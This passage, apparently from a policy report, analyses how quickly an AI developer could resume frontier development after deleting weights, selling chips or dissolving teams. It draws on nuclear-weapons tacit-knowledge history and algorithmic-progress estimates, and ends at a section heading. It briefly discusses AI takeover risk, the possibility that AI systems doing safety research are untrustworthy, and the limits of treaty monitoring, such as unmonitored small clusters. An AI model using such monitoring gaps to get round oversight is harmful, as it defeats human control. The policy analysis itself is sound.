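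A nation that stops while others continue also loses its lead. The MIRI draft estimates that even if the United States and China halted together, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the halt worldwide. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The data centre bill cites 2026 statements by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic supporting a slowdown if others slowed down too. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. That could slow those countries, but it would not affect chips they already had or made themselves.

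The nation would also have to police research at home, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires developers to report a training run. The draft would therefore ban research that makes AI more capable or more efficient to train, as well as work on better AI chips.

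Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and penalize banned work. The United States and China could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, whom governments could plausibly watch. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A few of them with ordinary computers might find a cheaper way to train models. The paper acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers but says uncontrolled development of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

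In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research could also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban is constitutional.

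## What is lost when a research team is dissolved?

When a developer dissolves its research team, it loses tacit knowledge that written records do not fully capture, and it has to hire or train people to get that knowledge back. Recent cases suggest that a rich company can do this in about nine months to two years, as long as other companies employ people with the right skills. The dismissed researchers keep what they know, even if a law bars them from publishing it, and other companies can hire them. The developer may therefore lose far more than the field does.

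### The argument that nuclear weapons can be uninvented

Two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argued in a 1995 journal article and a newspaper summary the same year that the atomic bomb could be uninvented, contrary to what people often say (MacKenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*). They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice, usually alongside someone who already has it. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but could not explain how. Textbooks of nuclear physics will survive, but tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it die without training successors. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, a state that wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original invention.

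A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives the evidence at length, part of it from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

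MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. A new designer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. In the late 1980s the country had only about fifty to seventy good designers. These designers used large computer programs, but considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25 percent of it. One designer tried to put the necessary knowledge into a secret textbook and failed.

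The spread of the bomb is further evidence. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Staff at Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, could read the data from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed in 1953. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

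### Why rebuilding is easier than inventing

Some of this evidence has other explanations. The Soviet Union also had to build an industry to make plutonium. Livermore had tried a new kind of bomb instead of copying a proven one. Some of the designers opposed a nuclear test ban, so they had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. And other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded.

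A state that rebuilt the bomb would have advantages that its inventors lacked. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that it would know the bomb works, and that useful skills would survive in nuclear power stations and the conventional explosives industry. It might also need less skill if it accepted a crude bomb.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s test of how much newcomers could do. The Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. But they did not have to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe lies in machining the parts and casting the explosives.

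The historian Michael Dennis takes a middle position in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), arguing that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but rarely stops it. In 1982, China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but Pakistan still had to learn for itself how to build one. Dennis also points out that manufacturers gradually build skills into equipment. Copying DNA once took a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it.

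### Remaking Fogbank

The United States accidentally lost some of its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in several of its nuclear warheads, including the Navy's W76. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and then dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000 it began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to a March 2009 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had left.

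The agency planned to open a new factory in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process, but the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" did not solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby.

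A 2016 column in a Microsoft magazine for programmers explains that the new Fogbank was too pure, because modern methods of cleaning the ingredients removed impurities that the material needed. The original makers may not have known that the impurities mattered, in which case even careful records would not have included them.

The nuclear weapons agency denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that retirements had only made it harder to build a new factory. The GAO partly supports this, since the delay to the warheads almost exactly matched the delay in opening the factory. Lost know-how was therefore only part of the problem, and relearning took perhaps a few years. But the agency had been confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, and a developer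 returning from a long halt could make the same mistake.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do other work

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. They set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that paid these scientists to do civilian research. By March 1996 the Moscow centre's grants had covered at least part of the salaries of about 12,500 scientists and engineers, according to the US National Academies. The GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that the United States had provided $227 million for the two centres by 2001.

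The centres reached only a minority of the scientists who caused the most concern. American-funded projects employed about 6,500 senior weapons scientists in 2000, when estimates of their total number ran from 30,000 to 75,000. The range is wide because the US government did not know how many of these scientists there were or where they all worked.

A separate US Department of Energy programme had started or completed 929 projects by October 2007, according to the environmental group Bellona (2008). The department said the programme had engaged more than 16,770 scientists, but FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported that this figure included people with no weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A senior congressman asked whether the United States had paid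 to train a new generation of Russian weapons scientists.

Western governments mainly wanted to keep weapons skills from spreading to other countries, so they paid scientists to stay where they were. The payments also helped Russia keep its weapons institutes going. An AI developer faces the same conflict. If it pays its researchers to stay and do other work, as Anthropic is doing with some of its staff, rivals gain nothing, but the developer can move them back in a day. Dismissing them would make the original work slower to resume, but rivals could then hire them.

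### How much of AI know-how is tacit

AI developers record more of their work than weapons laboratories could. The code for a training run specifies nearly every step, and a computer can run it again. But the code does not record why the team rejected other methods, or how an experienced researcher recognizes early that a run is going wrong. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments and fail at larger scale. A team that can guess which ideas will work at larger scale avoids many expensive failures, and a new team would have to learn to make these guesses from experience.

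AI researchers can gain experience much faster than bomb designers could. A nuclear test was expensive and destroyed the instruments closest to the explosion, whereas an AI researcher can run several small experiments in a day and measure almost everything. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less than 8 H100 equivalents to develop, or about 10²¹ operations in total, which eight H100s can perform in under four days at 40 percent utilisation.

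The relevant skills are also more widespread. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter to frontier AI. Suppose there are 30,000, a worldwide halt stops all their work, and each year a tenth of those still available become unable or unwilling to return. After 20 years, about 3,600 would remain, many times the number of people who designed America's bombs. On these invented figures, a halt would have to last decades before a developer ran out of experienced people.

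But their judgement might fade much sooner. When the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1958, some senior designers left and younger ones came to trust their computer programs too much, according to people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed. After testing resumed three years later, one test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. AI researchers who return after a few years might make similar mistakes, but they could discover them with much cheaper experiments.

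### How quickly companies have built AI teams

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July with eleven co-founders, several of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The company raised $12 billion in 2024 and installed 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis. Its Grok 2 model came close to the best models in public rankings in August 2024, and Grok 3 led one of those rankings in February 2025. xAI thus took 17 to 23 months from its incorporation to catch up. It started with no models or code of its own, but its founders brought years of experience from rivals.

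Meta rebuilt faster, but it started from a much stronger position, with very large data centres, a great deal of data and an AI workforce already in place. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million each. The group took a little over nine months to release its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and testers placed it close behind the leading models.

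Experience at a leading laboratory helps but may not be essential. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and staffed it largely with recent graduates of Chinese universities. DeepSeek's V3 model rivalled leading American models 17 months later. But DeepSeek started with about 10,000 Nvidia chips and engineers who had used them for trading.

Hiring an experienced team does not guarantee quick success either. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup with about 70 employees, in a deal reportedly worth $650 million. Microsoft's new AI group took 17 months to present a large language model it had trained from scratch, and the model ranked only thirteenth on a popular leaderboard. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in the meantime, so it had less reason to hurry.

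| Team | Start | Model | Time taken | What the team inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 2 and Grok 3, competitive | 17 to 23 months | Founders with experience at rivals |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | V3, competitive | 17 months | A hedge fund's chips, money and engineers |
| Microsoft's AI group | March 2024 | MAI-1-preview, not among the leaders | 17 months | Most of Inflection's staff, Microsoft's money and chips |
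| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Muse Spark, competitive | About 9 months | Chips, data, code and an existing AI workforce |

These times include obtaining chips and training the models, so rebuilding only the team may take less time. A developer that had kept its code and records would have a further advantage over xAI, and it could try to rehire former employees. But three of the four cases are successes, and companies that fail to catch up attract less attention. The American companies also hired people who had recently been training frontier models. After a long worldwide halt, nobody would have recent experience.

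### Where the staff go

Dismissed researchers would easily find work elsewhere. In 2023, Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Anthropic hired him within two weeks. Members of a dissolved team could also start a competitor, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021.

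Suppose a developer dismisses 1,000 of the world's 30,000 relevant researchers and 800 of them join rivals. The developer loses its whole team, but the field loses only 200 people, or less than 1 percent. Research across the field might speed up for a while, because the 800 would take what they know to companies that had not yet discovered it.

In California, where most leading American developers are based, a developer cannot use a contract to stop its former researchers from joining a competitor. State law has voided most non-compete agreements since 1872, and since 2024 it has also barred employers from enforcing those that employees signed in other states. An owner who sells a business may promise not to compete with the buyer, but this exception would not cover ordinary researchers. Companies also may not agree to avoid recruiting each other's employees. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe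 agreed in 2015 to pay $415 million to settle claims that they had done so.

Trade secret law gives a developer some protection. A former employee may not take files or reveal secret methods, but California courts will not bar them from a new job merely because they might be unable to avoid using secret knowledge there. Tacit knowledge is especially hard to protect, since a company can rarely prove that a former employee's good judgement came from its failed experiments.

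Other places allow stricter terms. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some employees in Britain for up to a year while they waited to join a competitor. A Californian developer could likewise keep researchers on its payroll without letting them work on frontier models, but they could resign at any time.

### What a ban on research would change

Researchers who leave a developer could not lawfully continue their work elsewhere if governments banned it everywhere, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes. Scher, who co-wrote it, has since examined 28 ways to help governments check that researchers comply.

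Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, automated systems could screen code for forbidden research and report only violations, so inspectors would not have to read all of it.

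Small experiments would be very hard to detect. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study required 8 H100 equivalents, and the draft agreement leaves 16 unmonitored. A secret team would still need many more chips to test its ideas at scale and use them to train a frontier model. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. These reviews would keep a secret team from using its discoveries on monitored chips, but not on a large cluster that inspectors had not found.

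Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would avoid illegal research. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort devoted to frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. If progress were proportional to effort, what took a year before the ban would take 10 to 100 years. But a small number of talented people may produce a large share of the important ideas, and the people most willing to break the law would not be a random sample of researchers. If AI also made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, the effective effort would be 10 to 100 percent of its old level, and the ban might achieve little.

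### AI systems that replace researchers

AI systems already write code and run experiments, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that they do a substantial part of the work. A developer that dismissed its researchers but kept its models and chips would therefore keep much of its research capacity. Scher expects AI to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. Once AI can do all of it, a developer will need chips and a capable model to resume research, but hardly any researchers.

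AI can also help a new team learn what the old one knew. It can explain an unfamiliar code base, search years of experiment logs and repeat old tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Today's models learn from examples rather than written rules, so they can pick up some skills that nobody has put into words, if those skills leave traces in code or text.

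Suppose a developer needs four months to recruit a new team and another eight for the team to learn the developer's systems and develop good judgement. If AI halves the learning time, the total falls from twelve months to eight. If a few people supervising AI systems can do the whole job, the developer needs to recruit only those few and may be ready within weeks.

Choosing which ideas get months of time on a large cluster may be the work that needs people longest, because mistakes there are expensive. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on these choices and how much on the number of chips. Still, dissolving a team in 2026 probably delays a developer less than it would have in 2023, and the delay will shrink further as AI systems improve.

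### What dissolving a team costs

Severance pay would be a minor expense for a leading developer. When Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, it offered American employees 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. On those terms, 1,000 researchers with three years' service and salaries of $500,000 would receive about $210 million, a little more than Anthropic's daily revenue.

Compensating researchers for lost shares would cost much more. Companies usually hand over an employee's shares in stages over four years, and someone who leaves early loses the rest. A researcher dismissed halfway through a $10 million grant would lose $5 million, and compensating 1,000 such people would cost $5 billion. Researchers who were not compensated would have a strong reason to oppose the plan.

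The developer would also lose people who know how its models fail. If it still served those models to customers, it would need staff to find security flaws and investigate accidents. But keeping a safety team would preserve much of the knowledge needed to resume development. For example, in 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, which OpenAI later used to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

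Besides their income, researchers could lose some of their privacy and, if they are foreign, their right to stay in the country. Those in the United States on an H-1B work visa usually have 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change their immigration status or leave. Under a worldwide ban, researchers could not look for the same work anywhere. Some of the checks that Scher examines would also continue after they moved to other work, including interviews, lie detector tests and monitoring software on work devices. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression.

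A government that ended these careers by law could pay the researchers to do other work, as the science centres did in Russia and Ukraine. Supporting 30,000 researchers at $200,000 a year each would cost $6 billion a year, about a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Many would probably earn less than before, so a well-funded secret project could still tempt some of them.

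## How long would resumption take with several measures in force?

A developer that has given up several things can replace most of them at the same time, so the combined delay is usually shorter than the sum of the separate delays. The delay can also shrink during the halt, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for any given capability. A training run that takes most of a year today might take a month or less after a two-year halt.

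### One developer, three packages

Resuming would take as long as it takes to decide and lift legal bars, then to restore whichever of chips, staff and infrastructure takes longest, and then to train the model. Barnett and Scher list among their open research questions how long an actor would need to make AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given capability, so any worked example relies partly on assumptions.

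Suppose a developer halts just after training a model with 10²⁷ operations, a run that takes 290 days on its 100,000 H100s. It later wants a model as capable as that one. It has done one of three things:

- deleted the weights and kept everything else
- deleted the weights and sold its chips
- deleted the weights, destroyed its chips and dissolved its team, while a new law forbids it to train frontier models

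The last package has to include deleting the old model. Otherwise the developer could run it again as soon as it found the few chips needed.

| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to resume, with no legal bar | 1 month | Assumed | A board vote and some planning |
| Deciding and getting the law repealed | 12 months | Assumed | Repeals can take days or years |
| Renting 100,000 H100s | 2 months | Estimated | The schedule of Anthropic's Colossus deal |
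| Buying 100,000 H100s | 12 months | Estimated | Past waits of 3 to 11 months, plus installation |
| Rebuilding the team | 8 months | Assumed | Four months to recruit and four to learn, with AI's help |
| Restoring buildings and power | None | Assumed | The developer keeps both |
| Top speed of an H100 | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Measured | Nvidia's published figure, rounded |
| Share of top speed achieved | 40 percent | Assumed | An efficient training run |
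| Training compute | 10²⁷ operations | Assumed | About twice Grok 4's |

The last three inputs give the 290 days, or 9.5 months. The results, in months, are:

| Package | Decision and law | Slowest restoration | Training | Total | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights deleted | 1 | 0 | 9.5 | 10.5 | Training |
| Weights deleted, chips sold; developer rents | 1 | 2 (chips) | 9.5 | 12.5 | Training |
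| Weights deleted, chips sold; developer buys | 1 | 12 (chips) | 9.5 | 22.5 | Chips |
| All measures and a law; developer rents | 12 | 8 (team) | 9.5 | 29.5 | Law |
| All measures and a law; developer buys | 12 | 12 (chips) | 9.5 | 33.5 | Law and chips equally |

If the developer can rent chips, selling its own delays resumption by only two months. When all the measures are in force, the sale adds no further delay, because the developer can rent chips in less time than it needs to assemble a new team. If it has to buy chips, that takes longer than assembling a team, so losing the team adds no further delay.

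Giving up the buildings could delay resumption more than either. A developer that had to build its own site would need 48.5 months to resume under the full package if construction took as long as at Google's Fort Wayne site (about 27 months). If it built at the pace of Colossus 2 (less than eight months), the building would be ready before the chips arrived.

The totals also assume that the developer starts rebuilding only after the law has changed. If the law forbids training but allows preparation, the developer can recruit staff and order chips while it lobbies for repeal. The longest total then falls from 33.5 months to 21.5.

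### How fast better methods reduce the computing needed

Algorithmic progress comes partly from better network designs and training techniques and partly from better data. If the compute needed falls by the same factor every year, then on the same chips:

*training time after t years = original training time ÷ (yearly factor)ᵗ*

Researchers disagree widely about the factor. The often-cited estimate of three comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it alongside two other estimates, of about three and about four. One of these comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which finds that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. But this study measures the cost of running models, which need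 not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

Estimates that include newer models are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main studies of pre-training, whose error bars together range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess, which also counts post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", mainly because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

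The upper end of Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on a benchmark index, the analysis fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least compute. The weighted average of the resulting rates is almost 60 times a year, and the median is 16. The rates range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, so the average depends heavily on a few extreme results. MIRI's overall forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

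In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had inflated the result. The author left them out and still got 44× per year. The critic withdrew that objection but maintained that the method overstates progress, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the critic's forecast for one capability level implied a 13-fold drop in the compute needed to reach it within a year, which the author also thought quite likely.

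These higher figures describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls after someone first reaches it. That is the right measure for a developer trying to regain its earlier level of capability. But catch-up depends partly on learning from stronger models, so it would presumably slow if everyone halted.

Progress may also be less steady than a yearly factor implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains it measured to two changes: the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI cautions that the study extrapolated from small experiments to runs at least 100,000 times larger. If the finding holds, a two-year halt might bring little progress, or it might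 include one discovery that produces a large gain.

### The same packages after two years

At three times a year, the 290-day run takes a ninth as long after two years:

*290 ÷ 3² = 32 days*

At 60 times a year, it would take about two hours. The table shows how this changes the totals if the developer rents its chips and can use the improved methods.

| | At the start | After two years at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
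|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run alone | 290 days | 32 days | 3 days | 2 hours |
| Weights deleted | 10.5 months | 2.1 months | 1.1 months | 1 month |
| Weights deleted, chips sold | 12.5 months | 4.1 months | 3.1 months | 3 months |
| All measures and a law | 29.5 months | 21.1 months | 20.1 months | 20 months |

Deleting the weights loses most of its effect even at the lowest rate. The delays from changing the law and rebuilding the team remain, because better training methods do not speed up a legislature and do little to speed up recruitment.

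The totals are nearly the same at the low and high rates, but the number of chips needed is very different. After two years, the developer would need about 11,000 H100s to finish in 290 days at the low rate, but only 28 at the high rate, where 280 (35 standard servers) would let it finish in a month. So at the high rate, selling or scrapping chips would stop mattering within two years, as would any shortage of chips for sale. Inspectors would also have trouble, since MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

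All these figures estimate the time needed to regain the old level, not to catch up with rivals. If the compute behind frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, then after about 17 months a developer that kept the same chips would have a tenth of the compute a new frontier model needs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) expresses doubt that copying and clever engineering can make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

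### Open-weight models may arrive first

A developer that halts alone may not need to retrain, because it can wait until someone releases an open-weight model as good as the one it deleted, then download it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. Several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

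Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets about 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. The lag may be longer in cybersecurity, where Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

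A leading developer that only deleted its weights could thus probably download an equivalent model three to seven months after the halt began, before it could finish a 290-day training run. A developer that had also sold its chips could run the downloaded model on a few rented ones. A developer under a legal ban could also run the model, unless the law covered using such models as well as training them.

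The wait could be longer than these figures. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a developer's best unreleased model could be months ahead of its public ones. Companies may also stop releasing weights. In April 2026 Epoch AI noted that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed models and that Meta had wavered about releasing weights. Benchmark scores also do not measure everything a developer would want to regain.

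### What else shortens the wait

New chips are faster than the ones they replace. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the long-run trend in hardware at a 32-fold gain over ten years, or a doubling every two years. If a developer sold 100,000 chips and bought the same number of new ones two years later, the run that would have taken 32 days on the old chips would take about 16. That speedup would offset part of the delay from having to replace the chips.

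The halted developer can also copy what others publish. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less training compute. But *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that knew a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

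Distilling rivals' models can probably reduce the compute needed severalfold, according to the same essay. The main evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to train smaller ones. One with nearly as many active parameters (the weights a model uses at each step) as R1 scored 73 percent on a mathematics contest, compared with R1's 80 percent, but the smallest scored only 29 percent. Rivals can also keep their best models private. The higher estimates of algorithmic progress already include some gains from distillation, so multiplying them by the savings from distillation would count those gains twice.

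AI systems that do research could speed up all of this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates the pace at Anthropic has doubled, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is plausible, and that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If algorithmic progress across the field doubled in speed, a threefold reduction would take six months and a ninefold reduction a year. After two years, the 290-day run would take less than four days.

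The acceleration could grow. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Epoch AI's researchers are more doubtful. One argues that a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research, because some improvements help only in large training runs. Another, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that millions of AI systems doing research might still struggle to divide up their work and combine the results.

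### What makes the wait longer

If a tenth of the remaining chips wore out each year and the developer did not replace them, it would have 81,000 left after two years, and the 32-day run would take 40 days. Those eight extra days are far fewer than the 258 that better methods have saved.

Fading skills could delay resumption more. A team that has spent two years on other work may need time to learn the new methods and recover its judgement. If that takes three months, the developer that only deleted its weights would need 5.1 months to resume instead of 2.1, which is still about half the time it would have needed at the start of the halt.

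An out-of-practice team will also make mistakes, but each mistake wastes less time when runs are shorter. If a run fails halfway and the team has to start again, it loses 145 days on a 290-day run but only 16 days on a 32-day run.

Neither effect comes close to offsetting two years of algorithmic progress, even at the lowest rate. Both would matter more in a worldwide halt, because methods would improve more slowly while chips continued to age and people to forget.

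### What would have to be restricted elsewhere

For a long resumption time to last, the forces that shorten it have to stop, and most of them lie outside the halted developer. Barnett rates how easily governments could reverse a failure to restrict most of these forces:

| What shortens the wait | What governments would have to restrict | Could they reverse a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train | Almost impossible |
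| Chips that nobody tracks | Sales, smuggling and secret stockpiles | Difficult |
| New sources of chips | Exports of chipmaking equipment | Difficult |
| Training spread over many small clusters | Research on the technique, and the memory of unmonitored clusters | Difficult |
| Dangerous open-weight models | The training and release of such models | Almost impossible |
| AI that automates research | The training of such models, and their use if someone trains one | Almost impossible |

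Restrictions on chips would not be enough by themselves. Barnett thinks governments would need at least some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If training methods kept improving, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not monitor every such card. The limits on research would also have to cover work on training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress.

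A developer acting alone cannot impose any of this. Suppose it did a fifth of the world's AI research, its researchers all left the field, and progress slowed in proportion. Research elsewhere would still reduce the compute needed nearly sixfold in two years, so the 290-day run would take 50 days instead of 32. If the researchers joined rivals, even that small effect would disappear.

A worldwide ban could do much more. If it cut research effort to 10 percent of its former level, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress again slowed in proportion, the run would still take about 233 days after two years, assuming an unrestricted rate of progress of threefold a year. At a sixtyfold rate, it would take 128 days.

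A single state can do more than a company because it can ban research and releases on its own territory, but it cannot stop foreign laboratories from publishing methods or weights. A long delay therefore needs an agreement that covers at least the United States and China and that each can verify. Some governments might stockpile chips in anticipation of such an agreement, which would let them resume faster.

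### Why weapons programmes stay dismantled longer

A state that gives up its enriched uranium faces nearly the same task if it starts enriching again decades later. One bomb requires about 5,000 separative work units, and no discovery about bombs or centrifuges changes the physics behind that figure. Centrifuges improve, but more slowly than AI. Iran took years to develop centrifuges that do roughly four times the work of its first model, while AI training methods improve fourfold in about 15 months, even at the lowest estimate.

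If the work needed to enrich uranium for one bomb fell by two-thirds every year, it would drop from 5,000 units to about 20 in five years. About two dozen of Iran's oldest centrifuges could then do it in a year, so a deal that allowed Iran to run 5,060 of them would have become useless long before it expired.

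## Which costs do all the measures share?

A developer or state that makes its restraint hard to reverse may slow its own safety research and let less careful rivals take the lead. It also can no longer correct a mistake quickly or respond to a rival that cheats, and it has to settle who will decide when development can resume. Careful design can reduce these drawbacks, but it usually shortens the delay.

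### Safety research that needs chips and strong models

People who call for a halt usually want to give safety researchers time to catch up. But much safety research consists of experiments on advanced models, so a developer that gives up its chips, weights or staff also slows that research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. A developer that had sold most of its chips could easily have run this experiment, but one that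 had deleted its best models might not have been able to. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size commercial models, which suggests that researchers need large models to test some safety methods.

Plan A would stretch the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A co-author of the plan argues that the safety work done in that time matters more than the number of years. Five years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than ten if, during those five, researchers got more help from AI systems and studied the kind of AI that later turned out to be dangerous. Findings from a long slowdown before the invention of the Transformer, for example, might have been mostly useless afterwards. Developers would also need spare computing capacity to use safer but less efficient methods, a burden called the "safety tax".

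The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent after a well-run ten-year slowdown and 20 percent without one. The estimate is 50 percent if governments enforce the slowdown with harsh computing limits and no exemption for safety research. These are the guesses of one person, who helped write the plan.

MIRI, whose draft agreement would halt development for as long as necessary, doubts that AI can do the safety research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the first systems able to try may not solve the problems quickly and may be untrustworthy. Stronger systems would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. If MIRI is right, deleting the strongest models would harm safety research less than Plan A warns. But human researchers are few and slow, so a halt that relied on them might have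 to last much longer.

### Rivals that keep going

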